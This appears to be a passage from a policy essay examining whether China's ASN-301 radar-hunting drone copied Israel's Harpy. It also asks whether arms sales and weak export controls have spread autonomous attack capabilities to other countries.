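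The case for copying is weakest for the seeker, the part most important to how the weapon chooses its targets. Anyone who has a Harpy can measure its wing, but recovering the software that sorts radar signals is much harder. Chinese Military Aviation reports that the Chinese drone has two new types of seeker, possibly for different frequencies. The ASN-301's published frequency band also stops at 16 GHz, while Zhu and colleagues list an upper limit of 18 GHz for the Harpy. An export version might have a reduced band, so the difference is only slight evidence against a copy.

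Zhu and colleagues explain in their review how anti-radiation drones generally respond when a radar switches off mid-attack. If the drone is still high enough to pull out of its dive safely, it climbs and searches again; if not, it continues towards the position it has stored for the radar. The ASN-301 may well do the same, though CATIC's figures don't show how it responds. But they describe this procedure as normal for the whole class of drone, so even if the ASN-301 follows it, that would not show that Chinese engineers took it from the Harpy.

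## Does the case show that arms sales spread autonomous attack?

It is easy to read the history of the ASN-301 as a warning: Israel sold an autonomous weapon, the buyer copied it, and the buyer now offers the copy to others. For the case to support that warning, four things have to be true:

1. The sale gave China working examples of the weapon.
2. Without the sale, China would have built such a weapon later or not at all.
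3. China reproduced the Harpy's autonomous attack, not just its airframe.
4. The capability then spread beyond China.

### The sale itself

The sale did give China working examples, most of which probably never left the country during the dispute over the upgrade.

The sale also spread autonomous attack directly, since China had that capability once it had the drones and crews who could use them. India, South Korea and Turkey, which also bought Harpys, gained it the same way. Arms sales can therefore give more countries autonomous weapons, whether or not the ASN-301 was copied from the Harpy.

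Copying matters because the buyer no longer depends on the seller. China was still ordering Harpy spare parts from IAI in 2003, which gave Israel, and through it the United States, some influence over the fleet. A country that builds its own drones can replace its losses in a long war and sell the weapon to anyone it likes.

### Would China have built one anyway?

Other countries offer a rough comparison. In *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a paper from the Israeli institute INSS, Aviram (2025) names Turkey, China, Taiwan, Iran and South Africa among the countries whose industries imitated or copied the Harpy. The table combines Aviram's examples with the German, French and South African drones in Zhu and colleagues' review.

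| Country | Did it buy Harpys? | Its own anti-radar drone |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | ASN-301 |
| Turkey | Yes | Kargı |
| India | Yes | None on Aviram's list |
| South Korea | Yes | None on Aviram's list |
| Taiwan | Reportedly | Chien Hsiang |
| Germany | Not known to have | DAR |
| France | Not known to have | Marula |
| South Africa | Not known to have | ARD-10, Lark |
| Iran | Not known to have | A version of the Shahed-238, of doubtful status |

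Owning Harpys does not seem to have been enough to make a country build similar drones, since India and South Korea apparently did not, although Aviram's list may be incomplete. Germany worked on anti-radar drones from the 1970s, before the Harpy existed, so owning Harpys was not necessary either. Aviram treats South Africa's ARD-10 as a possible copy of the Harpy, but according to one account, Kentron sold the ARD-10's designs to IAI, in which case the ARD-10 influenced the Harpy.

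Nine countries are too few to show much. Comparing buyers with non-buyers would be a problem even with more countries, because a country buys Harpys to destroy radars, and the same need could lead it to build a similar drone. Even if all four known buyers had built one, the purchase might not have been the cause.

Taiwan would be the most informative case, but it is unclear whether it ever had Harpys. Its state weapons developer, the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, first displayed the Chien Hsiang drone in 2017, the year the ASN-301 debuted. Wong (2019) reported that the institute showed a production-ready version two years later, with an airframe comparable to the Harpy's and the same kind of retractable side-force panels. According to Shephard Media's *TADTE 2019* (2019), the drone drew criticism for the similarity. Shichor had mentioned a reported Israeli sale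 of a newer Harpy model to Taiwan. If that sale took place, Taiwan is another buyer that went on to build its own drone. Otherwise, Taiwan built a very similar drone without owning a Harpy, which would weaken the case that China needed to buy Harpys to develop the ASN-301.

Shephard Media put the Chien Hsiang programme at NT$80 billion ($2.54 billion) over six years for 104 drones, or about $24 million each, compared with roughly $700,000 for each Harpy in Turkey's deal. Development accounts for part of the difference, and the budget may also cover launchers, bases or other equipment, so $24 million is a poor guide to what another drone would cost. The Defense Post's *Taiwan Orders 100-Plus Indigenous Radar-Killing Suicide Drones* cited the institute as saying production was on schedule for completion by 2025. Taiwan was willing to spend so much on the programme because it faces China across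 the strait. China's Harpys may have been one of the reasons, though no source documents this. If they were, the Israeli sale helped to spread the weapon by frightening one of China's neighbours.

### How hard is a Harpy to copy?

Some political scientists doubt that countries can catch up militarily by copying. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying gives a country an advantage only if it can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the original maker's know-how also spreads fairly easily. Both conditions have become harder to meet as weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is held by experienced engineers and isn't recorded in blueprints. They contrast Imperial Germany, which quickly matched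 Britain's battleships, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive espionage.

Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that the most common objection is that a country with enough political will can find a way. He replied that will cannot replace experience, noting that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The Gillis' article quotes earlier work in which Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on autonomous weapons, warned that militaries might come to reverse-engineer each other's systems quickly as they relied more on commercial technology. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, continued the argument in the journal that had published the Gillis' article.

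The two sides need not disagree about the Harpy. Gilli and Gilli write about state-of-the-art weapons, but the Harpy's airframe is a small triangular wing with a 38-horsepower engine. Aviram compares the flight performance of loitering munitions to that of Second World War fighters. The airframe is much closer in complexity to the battleship-era technology that countries copied successfully than to an F-22. Gilli and Gilli's argument fits the seeker better, because the seeker depends on software and on experience in telling one radar from another.

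Gilli also told Gady that most countries lacked the communications networks needed to use drones in war. This helps explain the appeal of a weapon like the Harpy, which finds its own target and needs no link to an operator. A country can use it without building the network that remotely piloted drones require. For attacking radars, at least, autonomy may make a weapon easier to adopt.

China would probably have built an anti-radar drone eventually. The radars on Taiwan gave it a strong reason to, and Zhu Xiaoping's university was recruiting for such a project by 1997. The Harpys may have saved time, but the published dates don't suggest that they saved a lot. The first images of a Chinese version date from 2011, about 12 years after the last reported deliveries. If the copying began only around 2005, as Chinese Military Aviation estimates, it took about six years. The drone may have been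 ready well before anyone photographed it, so the time saved could be anything from nothing to many years.

### Did autonomy spread with the shape?

If CATIC's description of the ASN-301 is accurate, China reproduced the Harpy's method of attack as well as its shape. Aviram writes that passive radar seekers, such as the one on the ASN-301, work without human involvement.

It is less clear that China got this function by copying. Aviram assumes that the Harpy's imitators mainly reproduced its aerodynamic design and operating concept, and relied on their own electronics. Defence Security Asia asserts much the same about the ASN-301 without giving evidence. If they are right, China mainly took an airframe design and an operating concept from the Harpy. Chinese journals had discussed anti-radiation drones since 1991, so the concept was already public.

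Iran's Shahed-136 shows that a Harpy-like shape can spread without autonomous attack. It has a triangular wing and a rear propeller, and Aviram includes it among pictures of Harpy look-alikes. But Aviram lists satellite navigation as its only guidance. People choose the coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there without a pilot and crashes. It does not search for or select a target, so it hits the chosen coordinates even if the target has moved.

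Russia and the United States have since built drones based on the Shahed. Russia's is the Garpiya-A1 ("garpiya" is Russian for "harpy"). Reuters reported in 2024 that a Russian state arms company was making it with Chinese engines and parts. It appears to fly to set coordinates, as the Shahed does. The American drone is LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), which a Techtime headline calls an "American copy" of an Iranian drone. The US military describes LUCAS as autonomous, but that could mean only that it flies without a pilot. Public descriptions of LUCAS do not show that it can choose its own targets.

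The claim that the Shahed descends from the Harpy is itself doubtful. Aviram's caption for the look-alikes, "Imitations? Copies?", rightly leaves the question open. Iran is not known to have bought or captured a Harpy. It was developing its own attack drone, the Ababil, in the 1980s, while IAI was developing the Harpy. It could have taken the triangular layout from photographs or from the German and South African drones that shared it. Aviram also gives the Shahed-136 a range of 2,500 km, against 200 km for the Harpy, so Iranian engineers must have changed a good deal even if they started with the Israeli design.

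There are also signs that autonomous attack is spreading to drones without the Harpy's layout. One of the seven anti-radiation drones in Zhu and colleagues' review is such a drone, the Shahed-238, a jet-powered relative of the Shahed-136. It comes in three versions, one of which homes in on radar signals. Aviram doubts that this version is operational. If it is, Iran added autonomous attack by changing the seeker on an airframe it already had.

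Aviram notes that drones with camera-based seekers currently need an operator to choose the target, but expects target-recognition software to remove that need. A country could then build a Shahed-type drone that picks its own targets, without having learned anything from the Harpy. This form of autonomy would be more dangerous than the Harpy's because the drone could also attack things that emit no signal, including vehicles and people.

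The Chien Hsiang may already combine the two methods. Asian Military Review's *Taiwan Commits to Counter-Radar Drone* (2022) says the drone waits in the air for a radar to switch on, then uses a camera and infrared seeker with object-detection software to pick out the target. The article deserves some caution, because it also says the drone can detect a radar 500 km away. At that distance, the curve of the Earth would hide a radar at sea level unless the drone flew almost 15 km up, which is implausible for a small propeller aircraft.

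### Has the ASN-301 spread beyond China?

No export of the ASN-301 has been publicly confirmed. China has looked for buyers in the Gulf, where it has repeatedly displayed the drone at arms fairs, but nine years is a long time to go without a known customer. China may have sold the drone secretly, or few countries may want a drone that can attack only radars, particularly if they would have to supply their own intelligence on which signals to load.

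China's cheaper Feilong-300D seems to be attracting more interest. Norinco makes this drone, which is different from the ASN-301, although Army Recognition also calls the ASN-301 the Feilong 300A. The Defense Post's *China Markets $10K Feilong-300D Drone as Affordable Strike Option* reports a price as low as $10,000 and a range of up to 1,000 km. At that price, about 70 of them would cost what Turkey paid for each Harpy. The price is so far below the roughly $50,000 the article gives for the Shahed that it may leave out the launcher, the warhead or the seller's profit.

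Army Recognition's *UAE studies China’s Feilong 300D loitering munition* (2025) says that the United Arab Emirates is reviewing the drone for possible purchase. The report relies on unnamed "specialized intelligence channels" and does not report an order. Even a confirmed sale would not necessarily spread autonomous attack. According to Army Recognition's *China's $10K Truck-Launched FL-300D Drone to Overwhelm Air Defenses*, the drone's design mirrors the Shahed-136. If its guidance also works like the Shahed-136's, people choose its targets before launch.

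The cheap Feilong-300D could still make the ASN-301 more useful. The same article describes China combining the Feilong-300D with anti-radiation drones. A radar crew can avoid an ASN-301 by switching off its radar, but that is much harder when the crew needs the radar to shoot down dozens of other approaching drones. A country that bought the Feilong-300D might therefore have more reason to buy the ASN-301 later.

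### What could export controls do?

When Washington blocked the upgrade in 2005, it withheld the improvements IAI had planned for China's drones, possibly including a camera and a datalink. It could not take back the Harpys still in China or what Chinese engineers had already learned from them. The block left those Harpys as autonomous as before, and if the upgrade included a datalink, it prevented a change that would have made them less autonomous. Some variants of the ASN-301 may now have a datalink, so the block may only have delayed that feature.

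A refusal before the first sale would have achieved more. China would have had no Harpys to use, or to study for its own project. This would probably have delayed China, but the German and South African drones suggest that China could still have acquired this kind of weapon eventually. Export controls also do not apply to captured weapons. American officials have described LUCAS as reverse-engineered from a captured Shahed, and China learned from a captured American Firebee.

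Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, the main international agreement on exports of long-range drones, agree to control exports of complete drones that can fly 300 km or more. The ASN-301's advertised range of 288 km is just below that threshold, and the seller may have picked the figure for that reason. But the regime defines range as the greatest one-way distance a drone can fly on full fuel at its most economical speed. The ASN-301's four-hour endurance implies a total distance of about 600 km even at a modest speed, so the drone is very probably over the threshold by that definition.

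The Missile Technology Control Regime would not stop a sale of the ASN-301. Its strong presumption against export applies only to drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and the whole ASN-301 weighs 135 kg. For drones with smaller payloads, each government decides case by case. China is not a member, although it has a similar control list. The range threshold also does not depend on how a weapon selects its target, so the regime would treat a Shahed that flies to fixed coordinates the same as a drone of equal range that hunts for radars. Controls aimed at autonomous attack would have to cover seekers, targeting software and libraries of radar signals, which are harder to copy than an airframe but much easier to hide.

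The UN talks on autonomous weapons might eventually fill part of this gap. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that countries at the November 2026 conference in Geneva pledged to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Israel, which first sold the Harpy, opposed them, as did the United States and Russia.
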